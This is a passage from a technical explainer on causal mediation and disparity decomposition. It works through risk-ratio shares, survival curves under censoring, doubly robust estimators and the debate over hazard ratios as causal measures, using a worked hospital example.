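*Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways* (2026) still assumes a rare outcome for logistic models because the required average has no closed formula, even with a single mediator. For a binary mediator, *Exact parametric causal mediation analysis for a binary outcome* derives expressions that don't require the outcome to be rare. Analysts who don't need a formula in terms of coefficients can avoid the assumption by using the logistic regression to predict a risk for each combination of X, Z and W, averaging the predictions with the general formula for ψ, and then dividing the averages.

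Another solution is to model the logarithm of the risk instead of the log odds. VanderWeele recommends this for common outcomes, because the 2010 formulas then hold for risk ratios. *Regression-based approach for natural direct and indirect relative risk* (Lupparelli, Nuti and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several mediators. These may be continuous, binary or a mixture, and may interact with one another. Lupparelli and colleagues chose the risk ratio partly because it is collapsible. With one continuous mediator and no interaction, the direct and indirect risk ratios have the same simple forms as above, and neither depends on the covariates.

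For a binary mediator, the indirect risk ratio of Lupparelli and colleagues is one average divided by another. In the hospital example, the average severity factor is 1.8 under x1 and 1.4 under x0, so the indirect factor is 1.8/1.4 = 1.286. Their effects compare people with the same covariates, so there is no spurious factor. Unlike logistic regression, a model of this kind can predict risks above 100% for patients whose risk is already high.

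### Shares of a ratio

Factors multiply, so percentages of a ratio need care. Leave age aside for a moment and consider only the hospital's direct and indirect factors, which multiply to 1.929. For rare outcomes, VanderWeele gives this formula for the mediated share:

direct × (indirect − 1) / (direct × indirect − 1)

With risk ratios, the formula does not require a rare outcome. For the hospital it gives 1.5 × 0.286 / 0.929 = 46%. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by ψ(0,0,0) turns this into the indirect part, 4.5 points, divided by the total effect, 9.75 points. The 46% is therefore a correct share of the difference, but not of the ratio. It also depends on the order in which the paths are switched, as shares of a difference usually do. If the indirect path were switched first, the share would be 3 / 9.75 = 31%, although the indirect factor would still be 1.286.

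Logarithms turn the product into a sum and turn a factor of 1, which means no effect, into 0. The indirect share is then log 1.286 / log 1.929 = 38%. The factors are the same in either order, so this share is too.

Published studies use both methods. In *Estimating the natural indirect effect and the mediation proportion*, an intervention reduced the odds that participants had dropped out by month 12. The total odds ratio was 0.23, and the indirect odds ratio through attendance at visits in the first six months was 0.55. The reported mediated share is 40.8%, which matches log 0.55 / log 0.23. VanderWeele's formula would give about 24% from the same odds ratios. *The role of comorbidities in the associations between air pollution and Alzheimer's* uses VanderWeele's formula, so its percentages are not comparable with shares on the log scale.

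Logarithms do not help when some factors are above 1 and others are below 1. With age included again, the hospital's direct, indirect and spurious shares on the log scale are 93.5%, 58.0% and −51.5%. When the observed ratio is close to 1, these shares are as unstable as shares of a small difference. In *Quantifying Inconsistent Mediation*, Sium, Shafee and colleagues (2026) simulated a binary outcome in which the direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled. The true mediated proportion was −19, but the estimates from 10,000 simulated datasets of 5,000 people each ranged from about −107,000 to +12,000.

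They propose dividing the absolute value of each log effect by the sum of the absolute values. The "degree of suppression" is the proportion of that sum that cancels out. Both measures always lie between 0 and 1. They define these measures for direct and indirect effects, but the same calculation on the hospital's three factors gives shares of 46% for the direct path, 29% for the indirect path and 25% for the spurious path, with a degree of suppression of 51%.

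These shares are stable, but they don't show the direction or size of each effect. For example, two factors have shares of 50% each whether both equal 1.01 or both equal 3.

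## Survival curves: turning time to an event into an ordinary outcome

So far the hospital has recorded only whether a patient died within a year. Two groups can have the same one-year risk even if most deaths come in the first week in one group and months later in the other. Survival analysis instead uses T, the time until an event. Here T is the time from admission to death, but the event could also be something else, such as reoffending.

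The survival function S(t) is the probability that T is longer than t. Its graph, the survival curve, starts at 100% and never rises. The difference between two groups' curves is a disparity that changes with t. The restricted mean survival time summarizes a curve as one number, the average time lived up to a chosen limit. With a limit of ten years, a patient who dies after three years counts as 3, and one still alive after ten years counts as 10. This average equals the area under the curve up to the limit. Analysts need the limit because most studies end before everyone has died.

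### Patients whose follow-up ends early

Follow-up often ends before the event because the study closes or the patient moves away. This is called censoring. If C is the time at which follow-up would end, the hospital sees only the earlier of T and C, written M, and whether the patient died at time M.

Suppose a hospital follows ten patients. One dies in the first year, two move away in the second, and one of the remaining seven dies in the third. Counting the two who moved away as survivors gives a three-year survival of 80%, which is too high if either of them died within the three years. Leaving them out gives 75%, which ignores that both survived the first year. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. For each time a death occurs, it calculates the share of patients still under observation who survive, then multiplies these shares together. This gives 9/10 × 6/7, or about 77%.

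The method works if the patients who leave have the same prospects as those who stay. Plečko assumes this only among patients with the same X, Z and W, so C must be independent of T given those variables. Westling, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) note in *Inference for treatment-specific survival curves using machine learning* that the stronger assumption, without covariates, can fail even in a randomised trial.

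The difference matters if, for example, nine in ten of the older patients still alive in group x0 move away after five years. The patients left under observation are then mostly younger. With the death rates used below, a single Kaplan–Meier curve for the group would give a ten-year survival of 45%, although the true figure is 42%. Separate curves for younger and older patients, averaged by their shares at admission, give the right figure unless the patients who moved away were frailer than the hospital's records showed.

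Some patients of every kind must also remain under observation until time t. If all the older patients left the study after five years, Westling and colleagues would either end the analysis at that point or restrict it to the younger patients.

### The reduction theorem

The analyst cannot use "alive at ten years" as the outcome Y, because censoring leaves that value missing for some patients. Under the assumption above, the data still determine the distribution of T for each combination of X, Z and W. Plečko therefore replaces each patient's outcome with a number Φ computed from that distribution. For example, Φ could be the ten-year survival probability of patients who are in group x1, older and severely ill.

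His "Causal Reduction Theorem" shows that Φ is a fixed function of X, Z and W, because it is computed from the distribution of T given X = x, Z = z and W = w, which depends only on x, z and w. Φ can therefore replace the outcome in the standard fairness model, with arrows from X, Z and W and no random variation of its own. The formula for ψ stays the same, except that Φ replaces the average outcome of patients with X = a, Z = z and W = w.

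The analyst can calculate the result, ψ_t(a, b, c), at every time t and split the gap between the groups as before. The mix of mediators and confounders does not change with t, so the analyst has to recalculate only Φ.

For survival probabilities, this splits the gap between the groups' actual curves. A group's survival at time t is the average of its members' conditional survival probabilities, so ψ_t(0,0,0) and ψ_t(1,1,1) are the two curves an analyst would draw without a causal model. The same is true of restricted means, because averaging the areas under the members' curves gives the area under the group's curve.

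A group's figure is not always the average of its conditional figures. In group x0 of the hospital below, the median survival time is 7.7 years, but the average of the conditional medians is 9.0 years. Choosing the conditional median as Φ would therefore split the gap between the groups' average conditional medians, not the gap between their medians. To split the gap in medians, an analyst can instead calculate the whole curve ψ_t for each step of the chain and find the time at which it reaches 50%. Hazards raise a similar problem, because the people at highest risk die first, which changes the mix of those who remain.

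The theorem also does not replace the earlier causal assumptions. If unrecorded frailty affects both severity and death, the direct part describes only how conditional survival differs between the groups in the recorded data. It does not measure how long patients would have lived if the hospital had treated them as members of the other group.

### The hospital over twenty years

We now treat the hospital's risks as constant yearly hazards, meaning death rates among patients who are still alive. A patient's hazard is 0.05 × 1.5^X × 2^Z × 3^W per year, and the probability of surviving t years is e^(−hazard × t). A younger patient from group x0 who is not severely ill therefore has a probability of e^−0.5, or 61%, of surviving ten years. The shares of older and severely ill patients are the same as before.

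| Value after ten years | Survival |
|---|---|
| ψ(0,0,0), group x0 | 0.417 |
| ψ(1,0,0) | 0.290 |
| ψ(1,1,0) | 0.232 |
| ψ(1,1,1), group x1 | 0.288 |

Group x1's survival is 12.9 percentage points lower. The direct part is −12.7 points, the indirect part −5.8 and the spurious part +5.6. The signs are the reverse of those for deaths, so the positive spurious part means that being younger raises group x1's survival. The sizes of the parts still depend on the order of switching. If the spurious path switches first and the direct path last, the direct part is −12.3 points, the indirect part −7.4 and the spurious part +6.8.

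| Years since admission | Total gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −4.4 | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| 5 | −12.5 | −11.7 | −7.3 | +6.5 |
| 10 | −12.9 | −12.7 | −5.8 | +5.6 |
| 20 | −9.0 | −9.6 | −2.6 | +3.3 |

(Rounding affects some of the sums.) The indirect part peaks around year five and the direct part around year nine, and each then shrinks. They grow and shrink because all the curves start at 100% and fall towards zero. Nothing about the hospital changes over these twenty years, and belonging to group x1 multiplies the hazard by 1.5 throughout, so a shrinking direct part is not evidence that the hospital has begun to treat the groups more equally.

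The restricted mean is the average time lived during the first ten years. It is 6.51 years for group x0 and 5.45 for group x1, a gap of −1.06 years. This gap is the sum of a direct part of −1.01 years, an indirect part of −0.60 and a spurious part of +0.55.

### The weighted plug-in estimator

With two binary covariates, an analyst can fill in a table and average it. Real data have dozens of diagnoses and test results, and modelling the joint distribution of all the mediators is hard. Plečko's simpler estimator avoids this by reweighting the patients in the dataset:

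estimate of ψ_t(a, b, c) = average over all patients of S(t | a, Z, W) × [P(b | Z, W) / P(b | Z)] × [P(c | Z) / P(c)]

Here P(b | Z, W) is the probability that a patient with these covariates belongs to group b. Such probabilities are called propensities, and ordinary prediction methods can estimate them. By Bayes' rule, the two fractions give the patients the mediators of group b and the confounders of group c. For ψ(1,0,0) they reduce to P(x0 | Z, W) / P(x0). With two groups of equal size, the calculation is:

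| Patients | Share of all | Weight | Share after weighting | Ten-year survival in group x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, not severely ill | 44% | 0.91 | 40% | 47.2% |
| Younger, severely ill | 21% | 0.48 | 10% | 10.5% |
| Older, not severely ill | 26% | 1.54 | 40% | 22.3% |
| Older, severely ill | 9% | 1.11 | 10% | 1.1% |

The weights restore the patient mix of group x0, and averaging the last column over that mix gives 29.0%, as before.

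Plečko estimates S(t | a, Z, W) with random survival forests. Each of a forest's many decision trees sorts patients into small sets by their values of X, Z and W. Within each set, the method divides the number of deaths at each death time by the number of patients still under observation, then adds up these fractions. The sum is the Nelson–Aalen estimate of the cumulative hazard. For the ten patients above, it is 1/10 + 1/7 = 0.243. The forest averages the sums over its trees, and the survival probability is e raised to minus that average. For the ten patients, this gives 78%, close to the Kaplan–Meier figure of 77%.

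Any error in the survival forest or in a propensity model carries over directly into the plug-in estimate of ψ. Flexible methods also need a lot of data to become accurate, and the plug-in estimator has no simple formula for its standard error.

### Correcting the estimate with each patient's record

Plečko's second estimator uses what happened to each patient to correct the predictions. It relies on an influence function, which measures how much one patient's record shifts the estimate. Let ν(Z) be the average of S(t | a, Z, W) over the mediators found in group b among patients with confounders Z, and let R be the patient's survival record, equal to 1 for a patient alive at time t and 0 otherwise. Without censoring, the influence function is the sum of three terms:

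survival term = [1(X = a) / P(c)] × [P(c | Z) / P(b | Z)] × [P(b | Z, W) / P(a | Z, W)] × [R − S(t | a, Z, W)]

mediator term = [1(X = b) / P(c)] × [P(c | Z) / P(b | Z)] × [S(t | a, Z, W) − ν(Z)]

confounder term = [1(X = c) / P(c)] × [ν(Z) − ψ]

The symbol 1(X = a) is 1 for members of group a and 0 for everyone else. The survival term compares the survival model's predictions with what happened to patients in group a. If they lived longer than predicted, this term raises the estimate, with the most weight on patients who resemble the mix that ψ describes. The mediator term does the same for ν(Z), using the mediators that patients in group b had. The confounder term averages ν(Z) over group c. The estimate of ψ is the value at which the sum of the three terms averages to zero.

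*Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser, 2012) derives a function of this form for effects averaged over a whole population. Plečko's 2024 paper on interactions gives the version for people in a given group, and his 2026 paper adds censoring.

Censoring leaves R unknown for some patients, so Plečko replaces it with an adjusted record with three pieces. Let G(t) be the probability that follow-up lasts beyond t for patients with the same covariates.

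- A patient still under observation at time t counts as 1/G(t), which makes up for similar patients whose follow-up ended earlier.
- A patient lost at an earlier time M receives a credit of S(t) / [S(M) × G(M)]. The ratio S(t)/S(M) is the predicted chance that someone alive at M survives to t.
- Every patient has an amount subtracted for the time under observation, equal to the credit that similar patients would be expected to earn by being lost during that time. This stops the credits from raising the average.

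Suppose 5% of the hospital's remaining patients leave follow-up each year. Among younger patients in group x1 who are not severely ill, the adjusted record for ten-year survival is 1.18 for a patient still under observation after ten years, 0.66 for one who leaves after four years and −0.12 for one who dies after four years. None of these values sensibly describes one patient, but the average adjusted record over all such patients is 47.2%, the true survival probability.

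The survival and propensity models should not be evaluated on the patients used to train them. A flexible model predicts the deaths in its training data too well, which makes the correction too small. Plečko therefore uses cross-fitting. He divides the patients into several parts, fits the models (here gradient-boosted decision trees) on all but one part, and evaluates the influence function on the part left out. He does this once for each part.

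Because the estimator treats each time separately, an estimated survival curve can rise in places or go above 100%. Westling and colleagues cut off impossible values and then replace the estimates with the closest curve that never rises.

### Which models have to be right

Estimators of this kind are called "doubly robust" because they approach the right answer in large samples even if some of the models are wrong. Plečko writes that his is consistent if either the survival and censoring models are right or the propensity models are right. His formula instead implies that it is consistent if either the survival model and its average over the mediators, ν(Z), are right or the propensity and censoring models are right.

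Suppose first that the survival model is correct. The adjusted record then averages to S(t) even if G is wrong, because the credits and subtractions compensate for the error. So the survival term averages to zero whatever its weights are. If ν(Z) is also correct, the mediator term averages to zero too, and the confounder term gives ψ. In this case, neither the censoring model nor the propensities have to be correct.

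If the survival model is wrong but the censoring model is correct, the adjusted record is still right on average, so the survival term measures the error in the predictions. If the propensities are also correct, that error has exactly the same weight in the survival term as in the rest of the formula, and the two cancel. If the survival and censoring models are both wrong, the adjusted record is biased, and no propensity model can remove the bias.

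As an extreme case, suppose an analyst's models predict that nobody ever dies or leaves follow-up. The adjusted record is then 1 for everyone except patients whose deaths the hospital recorded, so every lost patient counts as a survivor. If 5% of the remaining patients leave each year, the estimate of ten-year survival in group x0 is 52% instead of 42%. Correct propensities cannot prevent this error, because estimating the survival of an actual group requires no propensity model.

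The gap seems to be in Plečko's proof, which deals only with the adjusted record. The proof subtracts the true survival probability from that record, but the estimator has to subtract the predicted one. Westling and colleagues estimate survival curves without mediators, and their result groups the models in the same way as the derivation here: either the survival model must be right, or both the propensity and censoring models must be.

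For the split in the usual order, the requirements are lighter, because parts of the formula cancel:

| Value | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| ψ(0,0,0) and ψ(1,1,1) | the survival model or the censoring model |
| ψ(1,0,0) | the survival model, or both the censoring model and P(X given Z and W) |
| ψ(1,1,0) | the survival or the censoring model, and also ν(Z) or P(X given Z) |

Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser tested the uncensored version on 1,000 simulated datasets of 600 people each. With a wrong outcome model, two simpler estimators that relied on it were off by 0.5 on average for the direct effect, while the combined estimator was off by 0.004. They also reanalysed a trial of job-search workshops for unemployed people, with depressive symptoms as the outcome and confidence in job searching as the mediator. The estimated direct effect was −0.031 using outcome and mediator models and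 +0.028 using weights alone. The combined estimate was −0.041 with a standard error of 0.022, so its sign is uncertain.

### Confidence intervals

The standard error also comes from the influence function. For a difference such as the direct part, the analyst subtracts one influence function from the other for each patient, takes the standard deviation of the results and divides it by the square root of the number of patients. The interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

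A ratio needs one more step, known as the delta method. The influence function of log(ψ₁/ψ₀) is

(influence function of ψ₁) / ψ₁ − (influence function of ψ₀) / ψ₀

To get an interval for a ratio, the analyst calculates one for its logarithm and then exponentiates both ends. After ten years, the hospital's direct factor for survival is 0.290 / 0.417 = 0.695. If its logarithm had a standard error of 0.05, the interval would run from 0.63 to 0.77. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference between two logarithms. To calculate its standard error, the analyst has to subtract each patient's contributions to the two estimates, because both use many of the same patients and their errors are correlated. Intervals for ratios become unreliable when the denominator is close to zero, which happens for survival ratios once nearly everyone has died and for death ratios in the first days.

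These intervals require more than double robustness. Westling and colleagues prove their validity when the survival, censoring and propensity models all approach the truth and the products of their errors shrink faster than one over the square root of the sample size. This condition is milder than it sounds because each model's error can be much larger than the product. With 10,000 patients, the benchmark is 1%, which is the product of two 10% errors.

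An interval for one time also doesn't cover the whole curve. Among 95% intervals for 100 separate times, some will probably miss the true value. Westling and colleagues calculate wider bands that contain the entire curve with 95% probability. A claim about when a disparity begins or ends needs such a band.

### Small groups and large weights

Large datasets can still give imprecise answers if one group is small, because precision depends mainly on the number of people in that group. In the intensive care data that Plečko analyses, the minority makes up 4.2% of patients, so each of its members has a weight of about 24 in the confounder term when ψ describes that group. If the smaller group has 10,000 patients and 90% survive, the interval for its survival rate is about ±0.6 percentage points, however many patients the other group has.

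The weights in the survival term can be far larger, because they also depend on how well the groups overlap. Suppose only 4% of the hospital's patients belong to group x1. Older patients who are not severely ill make up 40% of group x0 but 12% of group x1, so each such patient in x1 has a weight of 83 in the estimate of ψ(1,0,0). A sample of 1,000 patients would include about five of them, and their deaths would largely determine the correction for 40% of group x0.

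With 10,000 patients, complete follow-up and correct models, the direct part of −12.7 points would have a standard error of 1.0 point if the groups were the same size. If group x1 made up 4% of the patients, the standard error would be 2.9 points, and the interval would run from about −18 to −7. Censoring increases the standard error further, since the weights also include 1/G(t). If follow-up lasts to time t for only one patient in 20, the weight of each remaining patient is multiplied by 20.

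The usual remedy is to set a minimum for the estimated probabilities, for example by treating anything below 1% as 1%. Westling and colleagues mention this truncation as a way to meet their conditions in practice. It prevents a few patients from dominating the estimate, but the weights are no longer correct for patients whose probabilities were raised. The result therefore depends more on the survival model for those patients, even though the data contain the least information about them.

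## Hazard ratios and cumulative hazards

Medical studies usually summarise a difference in survival with a hazard ratio, which *How to interpret hazard ratios* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) calls the most common effect measure for such outcomes. It normally comes from the Cox model, a regression that in its simplest form assumes that the groups' hazards keep the same ratio throughout follow-up. In the hospital, every patient's hazard is constant over time, and belonging to group x1 multiplies it by 1.5. But the hazard ratio between the groups at ten years is 1.54 if the analyst averages hazards over the patients admitted, 1.33 if the analyst averages them over the patients still alive, and 1.42 if the analyst starts from the survival curves.

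### Three ratios from the same patients

The table gives each kind of patient's hazard, in deaths per patient per year, and each group's mix of patients at admission and among those alive ten years later.

| Patients | Hazard in x0 | Share of x0 at admission | Share of x0 after ten years | Hazard in x1 | Share of x1 at admission | Share of x1 after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, not severely ill | 0.05 | 40% | 58.2% | 0.075 | 48% | 78.7% |
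| Younger, severely ill | 0.15 | 10% | 5.4% | 0.225 | 32% | 11.7% |
| Older, not severely ill | 0.10 | 40% | 35.3% | 0.15 | 12% | 9.3% |
| Older, severely ill | 0.30 | 10% | 1.2% | 0.45 | 8% | 0.3% |
| Average hazard | | 0.105 | 0.076 | | 0.162 | 0.101 |

With the mix at admission, the average conditional hazards are 0.105 and 0.162, and their ratio is 1.54. Plečko's 2026 paper defines the hazard ratio this way, as one group's average conditional hazard divided by the other's. His ratio formula splits the 1.54 into 1.5 × 1.286 × 0.8, the same factors as for the one-year risks, because the hazards have the same formula as those risks.

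With the mix among the living, the averages are the group hazards, 0.076 and 0.101, and their ratio is 1.33. To see why the living supply the weights, start from the group's survival curve, which is the average of its members' curves:

S(t | x) = Σ S(t | x, z, w) × P(z, w | x)

A hazard is minus the slope of the logarithm of a survival curve. Each member's curve falls at a rate of h × S, where h is that patient's hazard, so

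group hazard = Σ h(t | x, z, w) × S(t | x, z, w) × P(z, w | x) / S(t | x)

The factor S(t | x, z, w) turns the mix at admission into the mix at time t.

The remaining ratio uses the groups' cumulative hazards, which are the negative logarithms of their survival probabilities. After ten years the cumulative hazards are −log 0.417 = 0.875 and −log 0.288 = 1.244, and their ratio is 1.42.

The survival distributions of the two groups do not determine Plečko's ratio, although he lists it among measures that compare them. If the hospital recorded age but not severity, the hazard for younger patients would be an average over all younger patients still alive, severely ill or not, and the ratio at ten years would be 1.30 instead of 1.54. If the hospital recorded neither, the ratio would be 1.33, the ratio of the group hazards, even though the patients and deaths are the same in every case. The ratios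 of group hazards and of group cumulative hazards depend only on the two survival curves, so they would not change with what the hospital recorded.

*Does Cox analysis of a randomized survival study yield a causal treatment effect?* (Aalen, Cook and Røysland, 2015) describes an imaginary trial that helps interpret the 1.54. An identical living person replaces anyone who dies, so the mix of patients never changes. If the hospital refilled its beds this way, group x1 would have 1.54 times as many deaths per bed per year as group x0. Real patient groups are not replenished like this, so the figure describes the risks that patients bring and face, not the deaths one would count in year ten.

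### Why averaging first gives a different answer

A patient's survival probability is e raised to minus their cumulative hazard. Because this function is convex, the average survival probability is higher than the survival probability at the average cumulative hazard. In group x0, the average conditional cumulative hazard after ten years is 10 × 0.105 = 1.05, which would mean 35% survival, but 42% of patients are alive. In group x1, it is 1.62, which would mean 20% survival, but 29% are alive. The ratio of these average hazards is again 1.62 / 1.05 = 1.54, so the cumulative version of Plečko's ratio also differs from the observed 1.42.

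Group hazards fall over time because the patients at highest risk die first. When the conditional hazards are constant, differentiating the formula above shows that the group hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance of the conditional hazards among surviving patients. At admission, that rate is 0.005 a year in group x0 and 0.012 in group x1, or 5% and 7% of the groups' hazards. Group x1's hazard falls proportionally faster, so the hazard ratio declines.

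| Years since admission | Average conditional hazards | Group cumulative hazards | Group hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.53 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 1.54 | 1.47 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 1.36 | 1.27 |
| 50 | 1.54 | 1.34 | 1.40 |

The ratio of group hazards is lowest around year 20 and then rises towards 1.5, because nearly everyone left in either group is younger and was not severely ill.

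A Cox model with group as its only variable would average the last column over the study period. Bartlett and colleagues point out that this average depends on when censoring occurs. With groups of equal size and nobody lost to follow-up, the model would estimate a hazard ratio of about 1.53 from a one-year study of the hospital and about 1.4 from a twenty-year study.

The three ratios stay close together when deaths are rare. If every hazard were a tenth as large, the ratios after ten years would equal those now in the year-one row.

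### An exact split of the observed cumulative hazard ratio

Plečko's formula divides averages, and a group's cumulative hazard is not an average of anything its members have. It can still be split exactly. The analyst computes the survival curve at each step of the chain, takes minus the logarithm of each value, and divides neighbours:

| Value after ten years | Survival | Cumulative hazard | Divided by the row above |
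|---|---|---|---|
| ψ(0,0,0) | 0.417 | 0.875 | |
| ψ(1,0,0) | 0.290 | 1.238 | 1.416 (direct) |
| ψ(1,1,0) | 0.232 | 1.461 | 1.180 (indirect) |
| ψ(1,1,1) | 0.288 | 1.244 | 0.852 (spurious) |

The three factors multiply to the observed ratio, 1.416 × 1.180 × 0.852 = 1.423. The middle values cancel, as in any chain of ratios, so the split requires no new theorem or further causal assumptions.

Raising group x0's survival of 0.417 to the power of the direct factor, 1.416, gives exactly the survival those patients would have with group x1's direct path, 0.290. The direct path multiplies every patient's hazard by 1.5, but the direct factor is smaller because the cumulative hazard ratio, like the odds ratio, is not collapsible, as Kenah shows.

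The factors 1.5, 1.286 and 0.8 describe how the pathways change the average hazard of a fixed mix of patients, while the factors 1.416, 1.180 and 0.852 explain the gap between the survival curves that the hospital would publish. The first set multiplies to 1.54, so it does not split an observed cumulative hazard ratio of 1.42.

The exact factors have costs of their own. They change over time even though nothing in the hospital does:

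| Years since admission | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.483 | 1.276 | 0.807 | 1.527 |
| 5 | 1.439 | 1.229 | 0.833 | 1.473 |
| 10 | 1.416 | 1.180 | 0.852 | 1.423 |
| 20 | 1.398 | 1.123 | 0.868 | 1.362 |

They also depend on the order in which the paths switch. If the spurious path switches first and the direct path last, the ten-year factors are 1.398 direct, 1.229 indirect and 0.828 spurious. The factors of the average conditional hazard are the same in every order.

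Confidence intervals are computed almost the same way as for survival ratios, but with the influence function of the log cumulative hazard, which is the influence function of ψ divided by ψ × log ψ. This denominator is close to zero when almost everyone is alive or almost everyone has died, so the intervals are least reliable at the two ends of the survival curve.

The ratio of the group hazards at a single moment splits in the same way. At ten years the factors are 1.38, 1.08 and 0.88, which multiply to 1.33. But estimating these factors requires the slope of each survival curve, which is much harder to measure than its height.

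For economic models of medical treatments, Jansen and colleagues likewise advise carrying each patient's own risks through the model and averaging the outcomes at the end. For the exact split, that means averaging survival before taking the logarithm.

### The dispute over hazard ratios as causal measures

The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán started the modern dispute in 2010 with a commentary, *The Hazards of Hazard Ratios*. His example was the Women's Health Initiative, a large US trial of hormone therapy. The hazard ratio for heart disease was 1.81 in the first year but about 0.70 after six years, as if a harmful treatment had become protective. Hernán attributed the change to selection. If the treatment harms susceptible women first, the remaining treated women are less susceptible than the remaining untreated women, and random assignment at the start no longer makes the two groups comparable.

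Aalen and colleagues put this in terms of a causal graph. Treatment and frailty both affect whether a person is alive at time t, so looking only at the living makes treatment and frailty correlated. For a frailty that multiplies the hazard and follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance δ, the group hazard ratio is

R(t) = r × (1 + δA(t)) / (1 + rδA(t))

Here r is the constant hazard ratio for each individual, and A(t) is the cumulative hazard of an untreated person of average frailty. R(t) starts at r and moves towards 1 over time. In a small simulation, treatment doubled everyone's hazard and frailty followed an exponential distribution. A Cox model estimated a hazard ratio of 1.36.

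In their example, a treatment halves every patient's hazard. With δ = 2, the group hazard ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.83 by time 2. A doctor might conclude that the treatment has nearly stopped working and withdraw it. The ratio would then jump to 1.67, because the treatment had been keeping frail patients alive.

Martinussen, Vansteelandt and Andersen (2018; journal version 2020), in *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios*, accept that a constant hazard ratio measures a causal effect in a randomised trial. It equals log survival with treatment divided by log survival without it, and both survival curves describe the whole trial population. They object to reading it as a comparison of risks at each moment. They simulated 20,000 people so that the group hazard ratio would be 0.5 for four years and 1 afterwards. The Cox estimates were 0.51 and 1.03, which suggest that the benefit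 ends after four years. Among people of equal frailty, however, the ratio stayed between 0.33 and 0.80 for all eight years.

A "causal hazard ratio" compares the two hazards at time t only among people who would be alive at t with or without the treatment. Both hazards then describe the same group, but we cannot observe who belongs to it. The ratio also depends on how a person's survival time with treatment is related to their survival time without it, so it raises the same difficulty as cross-world independence.

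*The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized* (Post, van den Heuvel and Putter, 2022) allows both frailty and the size of the effect to vary between people. The observed hazard ratio then depends on the average of these hidden quantities among exposed survivors relative to unexposed survivors. A given observed hazard ratio is compatible with any causal hazard ratio unless the analyst adds assumptions that cannot be tested with the data.

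Defenders of the hazard ratio mostly reply that a causal effect need not compare the same survivors. Ying and Xu (2023), in *On Defense of the Hazard Ratio*, go through the definitions of Donald Rubin, James Robins and Judea Pearl. Rubin's definition requires comparing outcomes in the same people, which the usual form of the hazard ratio does not do. Hernán and Robins's textbook accepts any contrast between features of the outcome distributions under two treatments, and gives hazards as an example. Pearl's definition also allows the hazard ratio, since the whole outcome distribution determines the hazard.

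Ying and Xu go further and claim there is no selection bias at all. They draw the graph for one treatment scenario at a time and show that, among people who would survive under that treatment, the treatment actually assigned is unrelated to frailty. That is correct, but survivors under one treatment can still differ from survivors under the other, and the hazard ratio compares these two groups.

Bartlett and colleagues defend the hazard ratio without this claim. In their example, a hidden gene raises the hazard fivefold in half of the population, and treatment halves everyone's hazard. By their formula, the group ratio rises from 0.5 to about 0.73 and later returns to 0.5. They call each value causal because it measures how the population's death rate at that moment would differ if everyone received the treatment. But they stress that the two rates would come from different sets of survivors,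 and they think other measures may communicate effects better.

The remaining disagreement is largely about the word "causal". Both sides accept the arithmetic, and neither can tell from a group hazard ratio alone whether an individual's risk has changed.

The three-part split has the same problem even if every assumption of the standard fairness model holds. Its direct step compares the same admitted patients, those of group x0, under two scenarios, as a trial compares its arms. After ten years, 36% of the survivors would be older if the direct path stayed at x0, and 31% if it switched to x1. The direct factor for group hazards is therefore 1.38 instead of 1.5.

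### How large the selection effect is

Selection can be real and still be too small to matter. Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, simulated trials in which treatment doubled the hazard and varied the strength of a hidden risk factor. Selected results for a factor that half of the participants have are:

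| Effect of the hidden factor on the hazard | Participants with an event | Average reduction in the estimated log hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | 34% | 2% |
| Multiplies it by 5 | 49% | 18% |
| Multiplies it by 10 | 57% | 38% |
| Multiplies it by 10 | 14% | 6% |
| Multiplies it by 25 | 62% | 58% |

A reduction of 38% turns a true ratio of 2 into an estimate of about 1.5. With the strongest hidden factors, the hazard ratio for some single years fell below 1, although treatment was harmful throughout.

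These results weaken Hernán's example. The overall log hazard ratio in the hormone trial was 64% below the first-year value, a larger drop than any in the table, and only about 2% of the women had an event. Selection could explain such a drop only if a small, extremely susceptible group accounted for many of the events. The estimate of 0.70 was also imprecise, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.14. Abrahamowicz and colleagues cite a review of 27 large trials, mostly of cardiovascular outcomes, that found no systematic weakening of hazard ratios from selection.

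That evidence is reassuring for rare events and for treatments with modest effects. It is less informative about disparities among very sick patients, where many die and the risk varies severalfold with severity.

### Claims that a disparity shrinks over time

The hospital's group hazard ratio falls from 1.54 to 1.27 over twenty years, but the ratio between patients of the same age and severity stays at 1.5. The fall, like the shrinking survival gap, is therefore not a sign of more equal treatment. Comparing patients of the same age and severity would reveal the constant ratio only because those two variables capture all the differences in risk.

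Suppose patients also differ in an unrecorded frailty that follows the gamma distribution above, with a variance of 1, in both groups at admission. Among younger patients who were not severely ill, A(t) reaches 1 after twenty years. By then the ratio within this subgroup would have fallen from 1.5 to 1.2, even though the ratio for each individual stayed at 1.5. A constant ratio does not prove a constant effect either. If the subgroup's ratio stayed at 1.5 despite such a frailty, Martinussen and colleagues' formula implies that the ratio among equally frail patients would have risen to about 2.5 by the time the comparison group's cumulative hazard reached 1.

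Selection can also make an effect appear to grow. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) describes a hypothetical breast cancer trial in which endocrine therapy halves the hazard for half of the patients and does nothing for the other half, who have a more dangerous form of the disease. The combined hazard ratio falls from 0.83 in the first year to 0.78 by the fifth, because the patients who do not benefit die sooner and those who do benefit make up a growing share of the survivors.

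A claim that a hospital has become fairer concerns change across calendar years, not time since admission. A better test compares the survival gap between groups for patients admitted in different years, at the same time after admission and with the same mix of age and severity. Every cohort then starts with its full set of patients, and a change in the gap cannot come from following one cohort for longer.

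### When to report survival or restricted means instead

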